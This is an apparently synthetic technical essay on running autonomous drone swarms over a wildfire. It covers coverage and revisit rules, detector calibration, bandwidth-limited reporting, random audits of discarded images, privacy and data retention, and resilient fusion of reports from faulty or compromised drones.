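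*Autonomous Uncrewed Aircraft for Mobile Operations in Severe Weather* (Bird, Frew and Argrow) describes a 2023 campaign that sent three aircraft into 14 storms and logged more than 27 hours of flight. People again chose the targets. On 27 May, a team was leaving a storm when a surge of sinking air, with extreme wind and rain, crossed its exit route. The team kept the aircraft inside the storm, accepted some rain and small hail, and recovered them afterwards. To make that choice, the team had to recognise the surge and know how such surges develop.

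The campaign's organisers sort the remaining work by difficulty. Keeping the aircraft spaced and monitoring sensors mostly require sharing data. Recovering aircraft, coping with a failed sensor and reserving airspace are harder because they require reasoning about what will happen next. The hardest tasks are deciding where to sample a storm and when to leave it, so choosing what to observe belongs in the hardest group, at least where the surroundings can destroy the aircraft. The campaign shows that the organisers did not yet have software they would trust with this choice. It doesn't show that people choose better, because no automatic planner flew the same storms for comparison.

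DeFelice (2024), in *On the Autonomous Implementation of Rain Enhancement Operational Maneuvers by UAS*, reports a three-week trial that delegated more to an uncrewed aircraft, which used its sensors and adaptive control to search for clouds suitable for seeding. A poor choice of cloud wastes a flight, so that decision is easier to delegate than flying beside a hail core.

### Coverage, revisits and calibration

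An adaptive drone uses a map to decide where to look, and its observations are supposed to correct that map. If the map wrongly shows a low probability of fire on a slope, the drone stays away and collects no data that would reveal the mistake. Better planning software doesn't fix this, so the fire service needs rules that apply whatever the map shows.

The most important is a minimum coverage rule, such as "no cell goes unseen for more than three hours". If changing a battery takes six minutes, each drone can make five flights in three hours. It must spend at least 100 of its 150 looks per flight on the rule, leaving at most 50 for its own choices. With a six-hour limit, the rule takes at least 50 looks per flight and leaves at most 100. The drone would have chosen some of the compulsory cells anyway, but the rule still uses many looks, and the fire service should set the interval by how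 far a fire could spread before the next look.

Some coverage rules don't ensure that a drone observes the whole area. In the model used by Dantas and colleagues, an operator can set a minimum number of visits to each cell, and a minimum of one ensures that the drone sees everything if the battery allows. The operator can instead require the route to collect a minimum total probability, but a drone can meet that requirement by visiting only promising cells.

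GreedyCover sets a limit on uncertainty at every point. The software may count a place as covered without a visit if nearby measurements are enough to estimate conditions there within that limit. This suits quantities that vary smoothly, such as temperature. If the model assumes that conditions change over 500 metres but the fire front is 20 metres wide, the calculated uncertainty will be too low and the drone may miss the front. Jakkala and colleagues warn about this kind of overconfidence. For fires, a limit on the time since each place was last observed is safer because it doesn't depend on the model.

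Forced revisits give drones a chance to find new fires and fires they missed earlier. Embers can start a fire in a cell that was empty an hour ago, so the map should raise a cell's fire probability as time passes since the last look. If each cell has a 1 per cent chance per hour of catching fire, a cell at 1.2 per cent after a search finds nothing should be at about 4 per cent three hours later. If smoke may have hidden a fire, the drone should look again from another angle or after the smoke has moved.

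A calibration check compares the map's probabilities with what people later find. Suppose crews or low flights in clear air inspect 100 cells where the drone detected no fire through smoke. If the map is right that each cell has a 1.2 per cent chance of fire, they have about a 3 per cent chance of finding four or more fires. If the true figure is 5.5 per cent, that chance is about 80 per cent. Finding four or more would therefore be good reason to stop relying on the detector in smoke.

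Software can also revise the hit rate. The planner in *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (2026) keeps separate estimates of hits and false alarms for targets of different apparent size. A fire service could do the same for different densities of smoke. It might start with the equivalent of nine hits and one miss, then add results from a detector that finds ten of 20 known fires in smoke. The estimated hit rate would drop from 90 to 63 per cent. The estimate can include only confirmed fires, so it leaves out any that both the drone and the crews miss.

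With the hit rate corrected to 50 per cent, a first look at a smoky cell is worth 0.10 bits, compared with 0.27 in clear air. A well-calibrated planner will therefore tend to avoid smoke, and the fires under it will still go unseen. The coverage rule has to stay in force after the calibration is fixed, perhaps with a requirement that the drone use a different sensor or tell the supervisor which cells it could not see properly.

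A drone can also fail in the opposite way, by staying too long at one target. A sun-heated rock, for example, might set off the detector on every other look. The cell's probability goes from 10 per cent to 67, then 17, 79 and 29, and another look still seems very useful each time, so the drone could use up its battery there. A moving fire edge has a similar effect because it keeps creating new uncertainty. The fire service can limit the drone to three looks at one cell per flight, after which it marks the place for the supervisor and leaves. Whether it also sends the pictures is a separate decision, subject to limits on bandwidth and privacy.

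### Stopping twenty drones from choosing the same cell

Drones with the same map and the same software will rate the same cell highest, so they will all head for it. The simplest remedy is to give each drone its own 5 square kilometres. The drones then don't need to exchange messages in flight, but one with nothing burning in its area can't help a neighbouring drone whose area is full of fire.

Alternatively, the drones choose in turn. The first drone claims a cell, and the second calculates the value of another look there as if the first drone had already looked. In the example, this cuts the cell's value from 0.27 bits to 0.11, averaged over the two results the first drone might get. The second drone then chooses an equally close, unclaimed cell if one is worth more than 0.11 bits, and can otherwise still join the first. A central planner can get a similar result by assigning all the routes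 together, and drones can also bid for cells.

A drone's claim on a cell must expire, because if the drone crashes on the way, its neighbours may avoid that cell for the rest of the flight. The map should therefore record "claimed" and "seen" separately, and only a completed look should count towards the coverage rule. Europhysics News (2026) argues more generally that shared maps help a swarm coordinate efficiently but need safeguards against outdated or unrepresentative information, a problem that grows when drones merge maps made at different times.

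When the link fails, two drones may choose the same cell because neither has received the other's claim. The extra look uses a few seconds of battery, and a separate rule has to keep the drones from colliding. A drone out of contact can reduce the overlap by returning to its own 5 square kilometres, where the others predict it will be.

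## Letting drones choose what to transmit

In the invented wildfire survey, each drone's equal share of the link to the ground is 0.5 Mbit/s, a fortieth of what its camera produces. At that rate, a 2-megabyte photograph takes 32 seconds to send. A drone that photographs 150 cells in 25 minutes could send about 46 of the photographs in that time if it sent nothing else. A 200-byte message giving the place, time and confidence of a detection takes about 3 milliseconds. The drone can therefore report everything its software recognises while sending people only a fraction of what its camera records.

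### Schedules, triggers and prices

The simplest rule is a fixed schedule, such as one photograph every 32 seconds. Everyone knows when the next picture is due, so a missing one is a sign of trouble. But the drone crosses a cell in 10 seconds, so it skips about two cells in three, whether they contain bare rock or a new fire.

Under event-triggered transmission, a drone sends a message only when something has changed enough since its last one. *SyncSBC* (2026), which describes a way to coordinate robot swarms, uses this rule:

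(current value − last value sent)² ≥ σ × sum over neighbours of (own last value sent − neighbour's last value sent)²

The designer chooses σ. Suppose σ is 0.2, a drone last reported a speed of 10 metres per second, and its two neighbours reported 12 and 9. The squared differences add up to 5, so the drone sends a new message once its speed has changed by 1 metre per second. As the reported speeds converge, smaller changes trigger a message. The drone compares each measurement with the last value it sent, so many small changes can add up to a message. A drone that compared each measurement only with the previous one might never report a fire that was spreading slowly.

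Sending only on change can cause problems. A silent drone may have nothing new to report, or it may have crashed. A change of wind can make all 20 drones transmit at once, and *Coordinated Path Following of UAVs using Event-Triggered Communication* (2025) warns that a large group's messages may exceed the link's capacity at such moments. If a sun-heated rock sets off the detector on every other look, the drone will keep reporting changes, so the trigger needs a minimum interval between messages about the same place.

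A drone can instead rank its pictures by how useful each is to the people receiving it, relative to its file size. *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (Qi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the usual method, which sends only the parts of an image where a detector's confidence exceeds a threshold. The paper's sender uses labelled images to convert confidence scores into probabilities. It adds up the probabilities in each region to get the expected number of true detections, then subtracts a penalty for each byte it would send. If the result is positive, it sends the region, sometimes as a smaller, lower-quality version.

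In a hypothetical example, one region has three faint detections, each with a 20 per cent chance of being real, and takes 1 kilobyte to send. Another has a single detection with a 90 per cent chance and takes 6 kilobytes. A drone using a confidence threshold of 25 per cent sends only the second region. If it instead scores each region by its expected number of real detections minus 0.2 per kilobyte, the first scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the second 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. The drone then sends the three faint detections and drops the more likely one, at least at full quality.

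Qi and colleagues found the same trade-off. On 1,610 drone images, their method needed 42.4 per cent fewer bits than a well-tuned threshold to find tiny objects (under 16 by 16 pixels) equally well. For objects of all sizes together, it needed 25.4 per cent more bits, because it dropped large regions first when bits were scarce. A fire service might accept this if it already knows where the main front is and wants to find embers. If it doesn't know where the front is, it should assign a higher value to large flames.

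The saving also depended on the detector's training images. On a second set of images, the method used 41.2 per cent fewer bits when the sender's detector had been trained on similar images, but only 6.5 per cent fewer when it had been trained on the first set. The smaller saving could not be distinguished from chance. It is therefore unwise to rely on a ranking during the first fires in a new kind of terrain.

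An early version failed because it gave every image the same number of bytes. In crowded images the regions merged into a few large ones, each of which could need more bytes than the image was allowed, so the sender transmitted little from those images. Dividing a radio link equally among drones could have a similar effect, because a drone over the flame front would get the same 0.5 Mbit/s as one over bare rock. If every drone instead sent only data that met the same minimum value per byte, the first drone could use several times its equal share while the second sent only status messages. Qi and colleagues tested single images on a bench, with no radio or aircraft, so the method would need a separate test on a swarm.

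### The age of the supervisor's map

Engineers measure how out of date a receiver's knowledge is by its age of information. *Cooperative Data Collection with Multiple UAVs for Information Freshness* (2023) defines this as the time since the latest update received was generated, so a picture's age is counted from when the drone takes it. If a picture takes 32 seconds to send, it is 32 seconds old on arrival when sent at once, and 160 seconds old if four others like it must be sent first. The age then keeps rising until a newer picture arrives.

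Shao, Yamakawa and Cheah (2026), in *Belief-Aware Scheduling for Predictive Wildfire Hazard Mapping under Sparse-Window Telemetry*, track both the age of the drone's latest observation of each region and the age of the latest report to reach the ground. A drone may have seen a slope two minutes ago while the supervisor's map of it is 40 minutes old. The coverage rule in the fire service's instructions limits only the age of the observation, so the supervisor's screen should show the age of the report.

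The simulated drone watches a fire area of 256 square kilometres over a weak radio link that carries about 200 bytes every ten minutes. For each region, it chooses how closely to look, how to describe what it sees, and whether to send the description. A yes-or-no flag for fire takes one bit per square kilometre, while the full measurement takes 32 bits. The receiver then predicts the fire half an hour ahead.

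When transmissions were 20 minutes apart, splitting the bytes evenly between them gave an average squared error of 0.150. A scheduler given the fire's busiest times in advance cut this to 0.093. A learned scheduler without that information reached 0.067, although this is the better score from two ways of running it. In a simpler version of the test, the advance information reduced the error by 54 per cent when transmissions were 20 minutes apart, but by only 10 per cent when they were 80 minutes apart.

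Shao and colleagues also removed one kind of information at a time from a simpler learned scheduler. On a landscape without strong patterns, removing the two ages raised the error from 0.110 to 0.133, while removing the current estimate of the fire hardly mattered. On a landscape with regular belts of vegetation, the ages made almost no difference, and a fixed map of fire risk mattered most. All the fires were synthetic. A supplier of such a scheduler should therefore test it on the local terrain.

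### Crops, reports and reconstructed pictures

Sending results instead of pictures reduces transmitted data the most. *Method of UAV Inspection of Photovoltaic Modules* (2025) describes a drone that inspects solar panels and sends compact fault reports. In one test profile, this cut the data by 67 per cent, from 13.2 to 4.3 megabytes a minute. The remaining 0.57 Mbit/s is still slightly more than one drone's share in the wildfire survey. Sending only results also means that nobody on the ground can check the pictures.

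A crop, a small piece cut from the full-quality image, gives the supervisor something to check. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) tested adding crops to a 0.8 Mbit/s video stream. A strict selection rule sent 59 crops, which took 1.5 per cent of the data, and the program that identified objects was very slightly less confident on average than with the video alone. A looser rule sent 110 crops, which took 3.1 per cent of the data, and average confidence rose by 1.6 percentage points. The test covered 60 frames from one video and had no reliable labels, so it measured the program's confidence, not its accuracy. Even the strict rule picked a crop in nearly every frame, which is another reason to set a minimum interval between crops.

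Drones can also merge their reports before sending them. In *Self-organised Communication-aware Control Structures for Robot Swarms*, Kelly (2025) simulated 25 robots that reported events to a nearby leader, which sent the operator one combined message. Messages to the operator fell from 10.0 to 3.7 a second. Robots also noticed events sooner, which Kelly attributes to their ability to switch between following a leader and acting on their own. Merging adds another point where information can be lost, and the reports may disagree.

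The most aggressive way to cut the data a drone sends is learned compression, which engineers call semantic communication. *Semantic-Aware UAV Command and Control for Efficient IoT Data Collection* (2026) describes the aim as conveying only the most meaningful, task-relevant information instead of reproducing every bit. A neural network on the drone reduces the picture to a short code, and another on the ground builds a picture from it. *UAV Cognitive Semantic Communications Enabled by Knowledge Graph for Robust Object Detection* (2025) shows its system missing fewer objects than a rival system on a sample image sent over a noisy channel.

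But a reconstructed image can look sharper than the data behind it justifies. According to *FlashSAM* (2025), receivers can infer missing pieces of an image from their context. On a hillside, a missing piece is usually surrounded by more hillside, so the receiver might fill in vegetation where there was a wisp of smoke. *QoE Optimization for Semantic Self-Correcting Video Transmission in Multi-UAV Networks* (2025), which names wildfire detection as a use, acknowledges sporadic semantic errors. A fire service that uses these images should label them on screen as reconstructions, and have the drone send an ordinary crop before anyone tells a crew that a slope is clear.

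### Finding the fires that nobody sent

Whichever method the fire service chooses, the supervisor judges the drones by what they send. In the earlier example of 1,000 cells, the detector flags 135 in clear air but only 95 in thick smoke, where it misses half of the 100 fires. A supervisor who sees only flagged cells gets fewer alarms in the smoke and may conclude that the fire is dying down. Checking every flagged picture would reveal the 45 false alarms but none of the 50 missed fires.

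Qi and colleagues measured how large this hidden part can be. With a standard confidence threshold, 41.5 per cent of all tiny objects were in regions that the sender never transmitted, more than were lost to compression and the receiver's detector combined. Ranking regions by value doesn't solve the problem. In one failure, the method dropped a region with dozens of tiny objects because the sender's detector had found only a few of them, with low scores.

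The remedy is to have people inspect a random sample of what the drones discarded. Suppose the software cuts the images into tiles and discards 10,000 of them, and a fraction *p* of the discarded tiles contains fire. The chance that 300 randomly chosen tiles contain none is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99 per cent. If more than about 1 per cent of the discarded tiles contained fire, a sample with no fires would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time, so the fire service can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate among the discarded tiles is below about 1 per cent. For any large sample without a miss, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

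One per cent of 10,000 tiles is still about 100 burning tiles. If the drones correctly reported 50 burning tiles on the same flight, the detector could be missing two in three burning tiles even though the sample contained no missed fires. Lowering the limit to about 10 tiles would take a sample of roughly 3,000.

The average miss rate can also hide a higher rate in smoke. If a tenth of the tiles are smoky, a sample of 300 contains only about 30 of them, and finding no fire in those 30 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 10 per cent in smoke. The fire service should draw a separate sample from smoky tiles. If reviewers overlook one visible fire in five, the 1 per cent limit rises to 1.25 per cent. Sampling also cannot find a fire that smoke has hidden from the camera.

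The detector must not influence which tiles are sampled. The ground station can pick places and times at random and request the matching tiles from the drones. Reviewers may also want the tiles that scored just below the threshold, since those are most likely to contain misses, but the calculation doesn't apply to them.

Reviewing the sampled tiles takes much longer than sending them. Sending 300 tiles of 50 kilobytes each uses the whole link for 12 seconds, but reviewing them at five seconds each takes a person 25 minutes. The supervisor of 20 drones doesn't have that long, so a second person should do the review. That person could reasonably check 60 tiles an hour during the flight, which would expose a badly failing detector, and the full sample from the memory cards after landing. If the reviewer finds one fire in 300 tiles, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. More urgently, someone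 has to send a drone back to that place and rerun the detector on the stored images at a lower threshold.

### What the drones must always send

Pictures should never delay the messages that the supervisor needs about each drone. These report its position, its health (battery, faults, the quality of its satellite positioning) and any change of plan, with the reason. If each of the 20 drones sends 200 bytes of this information every second, they use 32 kilobits per second, about a third of 1 per cent of the link. Because the messages are regular, the supervisor also knows that a drone that misses several in a row is in trouble or out of contact. *MEF-Explore* (2025), a design for robots that explore together, takes a similar approach. The robots always share their positions over a slow channel, and they share maps only when they are close enough for a fast one.

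The drones should also report on the areas whose images they don't transmit. Two bits can mark a cell as unseen, seen clearly, seen badly or flagged, so a drone can describe all 500 of its cells in 125 bytes. The supervisor can then tell a slope with no fire from one hidden by smoke.

The rest can stay on board. The original images, the detector's scores (including the low ones) and a timestamped record of messages and decisions let reviewers reconstruct what information the drone had when it made a choice. They may also become legal evidence. The memory card can be lost in a crash, so the drone should send its most important detections first.

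### Privacy

A drone filming a fire also records people who have nothing to do with it. The Irish Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the use of drones* says drones are highly likely to capture passers-by's personal data. On-board filtering keeps these images off the network, where others could copy or intercept them. But if the filter permanently deletes or blurs them, a reviewer can't check whether the drone missed a fire behind a house, or whether it filmed a resident who claims to have been filmed.

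A French case shows why it matters where the filter runs. A Paris police memo, *Note en date du 25 aout 2020* (2020), describes a tool that blurs a rectangle in the video whenever it detects a human silhouette. The tool ran on a separate machine that processed the drones' feeds. In January 2021, CNIL, the French data protection authority, sanctioned the Interior Ministry for using camera drones illegally, in particular to monitor compliance with lockdown rules. According to MediaLaws' *CNIL sanctions Ministry of Interior for unlawful use of drones*, CNIL noted that the blurring happened only after the drones had collected personal images and didn't ensure that people were unidentifiable. Silhouette blurring also has the same weakness as the fire detector, because anyone the software fails to detect stays unblurred.

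Moving the filter onto the drone would keep clear images off the network, but the drone would still have collected them. To avoid collecting pictures of gardens, the fire service can have the drones switch off their cameras, or mask part of the view, whenever the village is in frame. Keeping the aircraft outside the village boundary isn't enough, because a tilted camera's view extends well beyond 100 metres. With this restriction, the drones will miss a fire in one of those gardens, so the supervisor should be able to lift it for a stated area and time.

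Blurring a picture before sending it doesn't necessarily make it anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. For example, a ground crew may be unable to identify a blurred figure beside a shed, but the fire service probably can, because it has the unblurred original and the exact position. The draft is open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping*, so the details may change.

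The assigned parameters should therefore state what the images are for, who may receive them and when someone must delete them. A purpose limit can prevent an insurer from later using pictures taken to map a fire to look for unsafe roofs, but only if the limit is narrow. Vie-publique.fr's *Usage de drones par les forces de l'ordre* summarises a French decree of April 2023 on police drones, which covers security at demonstrations, terrorism, traffic, borders and rescue. A drone operator could justify many uses under such a broad list. Opponents who challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, complained that it didn't sufficiently limit who could receive the data or set out how to inform the public.

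Retention is where privacy and review conflict most directly. Deleting everything on landing protects residents but makes the random sample impossible. Keeping everything builds up a collection of pictures of people's homes that somebody will eventually want to use for something else. The fire service can encrypt the originals, open them only to named reviewers, finish the sampling within days and then delete what it no longer needs. For the invented survey, the rules might be:

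| Data | Sent in flight | Who may see it | Time until deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, health, changes of plan | Always | Supervisor and other drones | 90 days |
| Map of cells seen, seen badly or unseen | Every 10 seconds | Supervisor | 90 days |
| Possible fire | Report at once, crop when the link has room | Supervisor; crews get only the place and time | 90 days |
| Random sample of discarded tiles | 60 an hour, none showing the village | Reviewer | 14 days |
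| All other original images | No | Named reviewers, after landing | 14 days, or longer if someone has reported an accident or complaint |
| Images of the village | Only if the supervisor has approved taking them | Supervisor and named reviewers | 14 days, with the same exception |

To make the exception for complaints workable, the fire service should publish the flight times and a contact address on the day of the flight, while it still has the images. Otherwise, a resident who sees a drone over her garden may take a week to find out whose it was.

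## Combining reports from many drones when some are wrong

A shared map improves when several drones look at the same place. In the earlier example, a cell starts with a 10 per cent chance of fire, and a detection raises that to 67 per cent. If a second drone also looks and detects fire, the chance rises to 97 per cent. But the software also reaches 97 per cent if the second drone only relays the first drone's report.

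### Counting one detection twice

The detector has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so each independent detection multiplies the odds of fire by 18. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 2 to 1 after one detection, and reach 36 to 1 after two. A relayed copy of a detection adds no new observation, so it should not change the odds.

Copies are common because drones relay messages to get them over ridges. Suppose drone A sends a detection to drone B, which merges it into its own map and sends the map back. If A treats B's map as fresh evidence, it counts its own detection again. The probability rises with every exchange and reaches 99.8 per cent on the third count. This false certainty also makes the mistake harder to discover, because at 97 per cent the cell's entropy is only 0.18 bits, and the planner may never order the second look that would have shown that the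 detection was a sun-heated rock.

The usual remedy for double counting is a provenance label, which identifies the original observation and stays attached however many drones relay it. A drone that has already counted that observation ignores further copies. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes a design for mixed teams of air and ground vehicles in which each observation has an identifier, a value, a source, a confidence, a time and an expiry. Labels work only if the drones pass on the detections themselves, because a drone that receives just a combined figure, such as "67 per cent", can't work out which detections produced it.

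A label used to catch duplicate orders also has to stay the same when an order is repeated. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which two drones and a ground vehicle guarded a coast against an intruding drone. Each time the sensors reconfirmed the intruder, the software reissued the order to intercept it under a new number. An early version checked for duplicates by order number, so it treated every reissue as a new job and gave it to whichever drone was nearest. It sent both drones to the same point, where they collided. Checking for duplicates by target fixed the fault.

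Two observations can have different labels and still not be independent. If two drones photograph the same warm rock and use the same detection software, both may misidentify it. Software that combines reports therefore needs a cautious way to handle errors they may share.

### Covariance intersection

Drones that report a position can also report how uncertain it is. The covariance is a table of the uncertainty in each direction and of how errors in different directions go together. Covariance intersection combines two estimates *a* and *b*, with covariances *A* and *B*, without knowing how their errors are related:

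*C*⁻¹ = ω*A*⁻¹ + (1 − ω)*B*⁻¹

*c* = *C*(ω*A*⁻¹*a* + (1 − ω)*B*⁻¹*b*)

Here *c* is the combined estimate and *C* is its covariance. The software picks ω, between 0 and 1, usually to make *C* as small as possible. If the reports were independent, it could add *A*⁻¹ and *B*⁻¹ without weights. Covariance intersection uses weights that add up to 1, so two copies of a report give the same uncertainty as one.

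If *A* and *B* don't understate the errors in *a* and *b*, *C* never understates the error in *c*. Along a single line, *c* is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, with weights *C*ω/*A* and *C*(1 − ω)/*B*. However the errors are related, the average squared error of *c* can't exceed the same weighted average of *A* and *B*, which is *C*ω + *C*(1 − ω), or *C*.

Covariance intersection loses precision when the reports are independent. Suppose one drone locates a hotspot with a typical error of 10 metres east to west and 40 metres north to south, and a second drone has the reverse. If their reports are independent, treating them as such gives a combined error of 9.7 metres in each direction, while covariance intersection gives 13.7. With 20 independent drones that each have a typical error of 20 metres in every direction, ordinary averaging would reduce the error to about 4.5 metres, but covariance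 intersection would leave it at 20. Labels are therefore the better choice where the drones can keep them, with covariance intersection used only for reports whose history is unclear.

### Discarding extreme values

Covariance intersection relies on the uncertainty each drone reports, so it gives no protection against a drone that reports a wrong estimate with low uncertainty. Suppose nine drones estimate how far a fire is from a road. Eight correctly report 50 metres and one reports 500. The plain average is 100 metres, so a crew on the road would think the fire was twice as far away as it is. The wrong report could come from a broken rangefinder, false satellite signals (spoofing) or an intruder who controls the drone's software.

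Repeated averaging, a common way for drones to reach consensus, makes this worse. If the faulty drone keeps sending 500 metres while the other eight average everything they receive, their estimates reach 144 metres in the second round and 457 by the twentieth.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a version that trims extreme values. The designer first chooses *F*, the largest number of faulty neighbours that a drone should be able to tolerate. In each round, every drone then does the following:

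1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the *F* highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own and sends out the result.

Suppose *F* is 1 and a drone that measured 50 metres receives 44, 47, 52, 54 and 500. It discards 44 and 500, then averages 47, 50, 52 and 54 to get 50.75. The 44 was a genuine measurement, but the drone could not detect that.

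Trimming keeps the sound drones' values within their original range if no drone has more than *F* faulty neighbours. A sound drone keeps a false high value only if it has discarded *F* others at least as high, or if its own value is at least as high. In the first case, at least one of the discarded values came from a sound drone, because the false value it kept came from one of the *F* possible faulty neighbours. Either way, the false value is no higher than some sound drone's value. The same reasoning applies to low values.

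A faulty member can still influence the result within that range. In LeBlanc and colleagues' simulation of 14 members, when the others used plain averaging, one hostile member pushed them outside the range of their starting values. Trimming prevented this, but the hostile member could still have steered the group to any value within the range by constantly sending that value.

### How many links trimming needs

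Trimming can prevent agreement even when every drone works. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four drones and *F* set to 2. Each drone is linked to every other drone in its own group and to two in the other group. If one group starts at 50 metres and the other at 60, each drone discards the two values from the other group as extremes, so no drone's value ever changes. This happens even though the network looks well connected, since five drones would have to be lost to split it.

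Agreement depends on how many outside values reach a single drone. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that trimming reaches agreement if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no sound member has more than *F* faulty neighbours. A drone in one of the two groups then receives at least 2*F* + 1 outside values. At most *F* of these are faulty, and the drone discards at most *F* others from that side, so at least one sound outside value remains.

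A network's robustness can be at most half its number of members, rounded up. *Resilient Consensus Through Event-based Communication* (2018) says only a fully linked network reaches this limit. Twenty fully linked drones are therefore 10-robust, which is enough for *F* = 4. If every drone loses one incoming link, robustness falls by at most one. *F* = 1 needs 3-robustness, so the guarantee would still hold if each drone stopped receiving from seven of the other 19.

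Hills make it hard to maintain that many links, and checking whether the links are sufficient is slow. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient test for an arbitrary network, and checking every pair of separate groups among 20 drones would mean checking about 1.7 billion pairs. A designer can instead start with a small robust network and give each added drone enough links. Links may also come and go, as long as a sufficiently robust network keeps reappearing within a fixed number of rounds.

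### When a drone sends different messages to different neighbours

Some decisions, such as which of two fields to land in, require the drones to agree exactly. A faulty drone can prevent this by sending different messages to different neighbours, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves that if members can alter the messages they relay, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

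A group of three drones can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose drone A tells B and C which field to land in. B receives "north" from A, but C tells B that A's order was "south". B receives the same messages whether C altered the order or A sent two different ones. B must go north in case C is at fault. By the same reasoning, C must go south if A sent it "south". So if A sent different orders, B and C land in different fields.

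A fourth drone solves the problem. B, C and D relay A's order to one another, and each follows the majority version. If D is faulty, B and C each still have two correct copies out of three. If A is faulty, the other three hold the same set of messages and reach the same answer.

A swarm of 20 can tolerate at most six faulty drones. Lamport and colleagues' method sends a lot of messages for a slow link to carry. One order to 20 drones takes 361 messages to tolerate one faulty drone and 6,175 to tolerate two. Lamport and colleagues also show that agreeing only approximately, such as on a time to within ten minutes, doesn't reduce the number of drones needed.

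### What authentication proves

Digital signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 requirement. If nobody can forge a signature, C can't change A's order, and two conflicting orders signed by A show that A is faulty. Lamport and colleagues give a solution for this case that works with any number of faulty members.

A valid signature proves that someone with the drone's key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. If the signed message contains a time or a counter, the receiver can also reject an old message sent again. But a correctly signed report can still be wrong. A drone with a broken rangefinder can sign the wrong distance, a drone relying on false satellite signals signs the wrong position, and an intruder who controls a drone can use its key to sign false reports.

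In the coastal simulation, Borghoff and colleagues required agreeing radar and radio detections, a camera confirmation and a supervisor's authorization for that target before any drone could act. Each piece of evidence expired after a few seconds, and every order carried a record of the observations and authorization behind it. The software issued no orders in 60 runs with conflicting evidence, out-of-date evidence or a supervisor's refusal. But when the researchers fed in forged sensor reports that agreed with one another, the software confirmed a non-existent intruder in all ten runs with each supervisor setting. It then sent a drone every time the supervisor approved and never when the supervisor refused.

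The supervisor in these tests was a script, so the tests don't show whether a person would have noticed the forgery. A person who sees only the forged reports has little reason to refuse. In the wildfire survey, the supervisor could ask a ground crew or request a picture from a drone that wasn't involved in the original report.

The expiry times also limited how long the supervisor could think. An authorization 10 seconds after the first confirmation worked in all 20 runs, while one after 20 seconds always came too late. The software also wrongly dated a confirmed threat from when it combined the evidence, so two-second-old evidence could look new. A combined report should be dated from its oldest evidence.

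*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes moving the authorization check from ordinary software into a programmable chip, where it would be harder to bypass. The proposal is only a concept, with no prototype or measurements.

### Scoring how far to trust each drone

A swarm can also keep a running score for each drone and give less weight to those that have been unreliable. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a central monitor that checks whether a robot's reported positions are plausible and whether the robot completes the jobs it takes on. The second check can expose a robot that keeps its position errors small but still disrupts the work. The monitor classes each robot as cooperative, suspect or adversarial, and removes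 adversarial ones before planning the next routes.

*SHIELD* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested trust scores and quarantine in simulations of 8 to 32 drones under six kinds of attack. The system detected more than 80 per cent of compromised drones, with fewer than 15 per cent false positives. If those limits applied to each drone in a swarm of 20 with two compromised, the system would catch 1.6 compromised drones on average and might quarantine up to 2.7 of the 18 uncompromised ones. Most of the quarantined drones could then be uncompromised, so quarantine alone is weak evidence that a drone is compromised.

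A drone can also look for signs of attack in its own data. FIU News' *SHIELD activated researchers build a defense to protect drones from cyberattacks* describes one system that does this, which is unrelated to the other system called SHIELD. In laboratory simulations that included real drone hardware, it detected attacks in 0.21 seconds on average and recovered in 0.36. Because this kind of check doesn't depend on neighbours' reports, it helps when a drone disagrees with its neighbours and is right.

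### When the odd one out is right

Suppose eight drones report fire 500 metres from the road and the ninth, which can see behind a ridge, reports flames at 50 metres. Trimming with *F* = 1 would discard the most important report. *DASH* (2025), a design for ground vehicles, raises trust in vehicles whose reports agree once an AI program or a human analyst has confirmed them, and penalises a vehicle that deviates. Vehicles with low trust also receive less data. If the confirming program makes the same mistake as the majority, a vehicle that correctly disagreed loses trust.

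Requiring several sensors to agree can also cause true reports to be rejected. In Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, radar and radio sensors detected an intruder approaching from the east or the rear in every run, but the software never confirmed it because the fixed camera pointed elsewhere. Raising *F* or requiring more agreement protects against more faulty drones but makes it easier to lose a true report that only one drone could make.

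It helps to consider what each drone could see instead of counting votes. If one detection puts the chance of fire at 67 per cent, two independent looks in clear air that find nothing lower it to 2 per cent. If smoke has cut the detector's hit rate to 50 per cent, the same result lowers it only to 36 per cent. A drone that never had the cell in view should not count.

The map should also show where drones disagree. *IPEK* (2026), a trust system for road vehicles, represents disagreement by assigning weight to "trusted", "risky" and "uncertain". Suppose that in the wildfire survey one drone assigns 0.9 to fire, another assigns 0.9 to no fire, and each assigns the remaining 0.1 to "unknown". Dempster's rule, the classical method, discards the conflicting weight and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.05 for "unknown". *IPEK* uses Yager's rule, which moves the conflicting weight into "unknown"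 and raises it to 0.82. A planner can treat the higher figure as a reason to send another drone.

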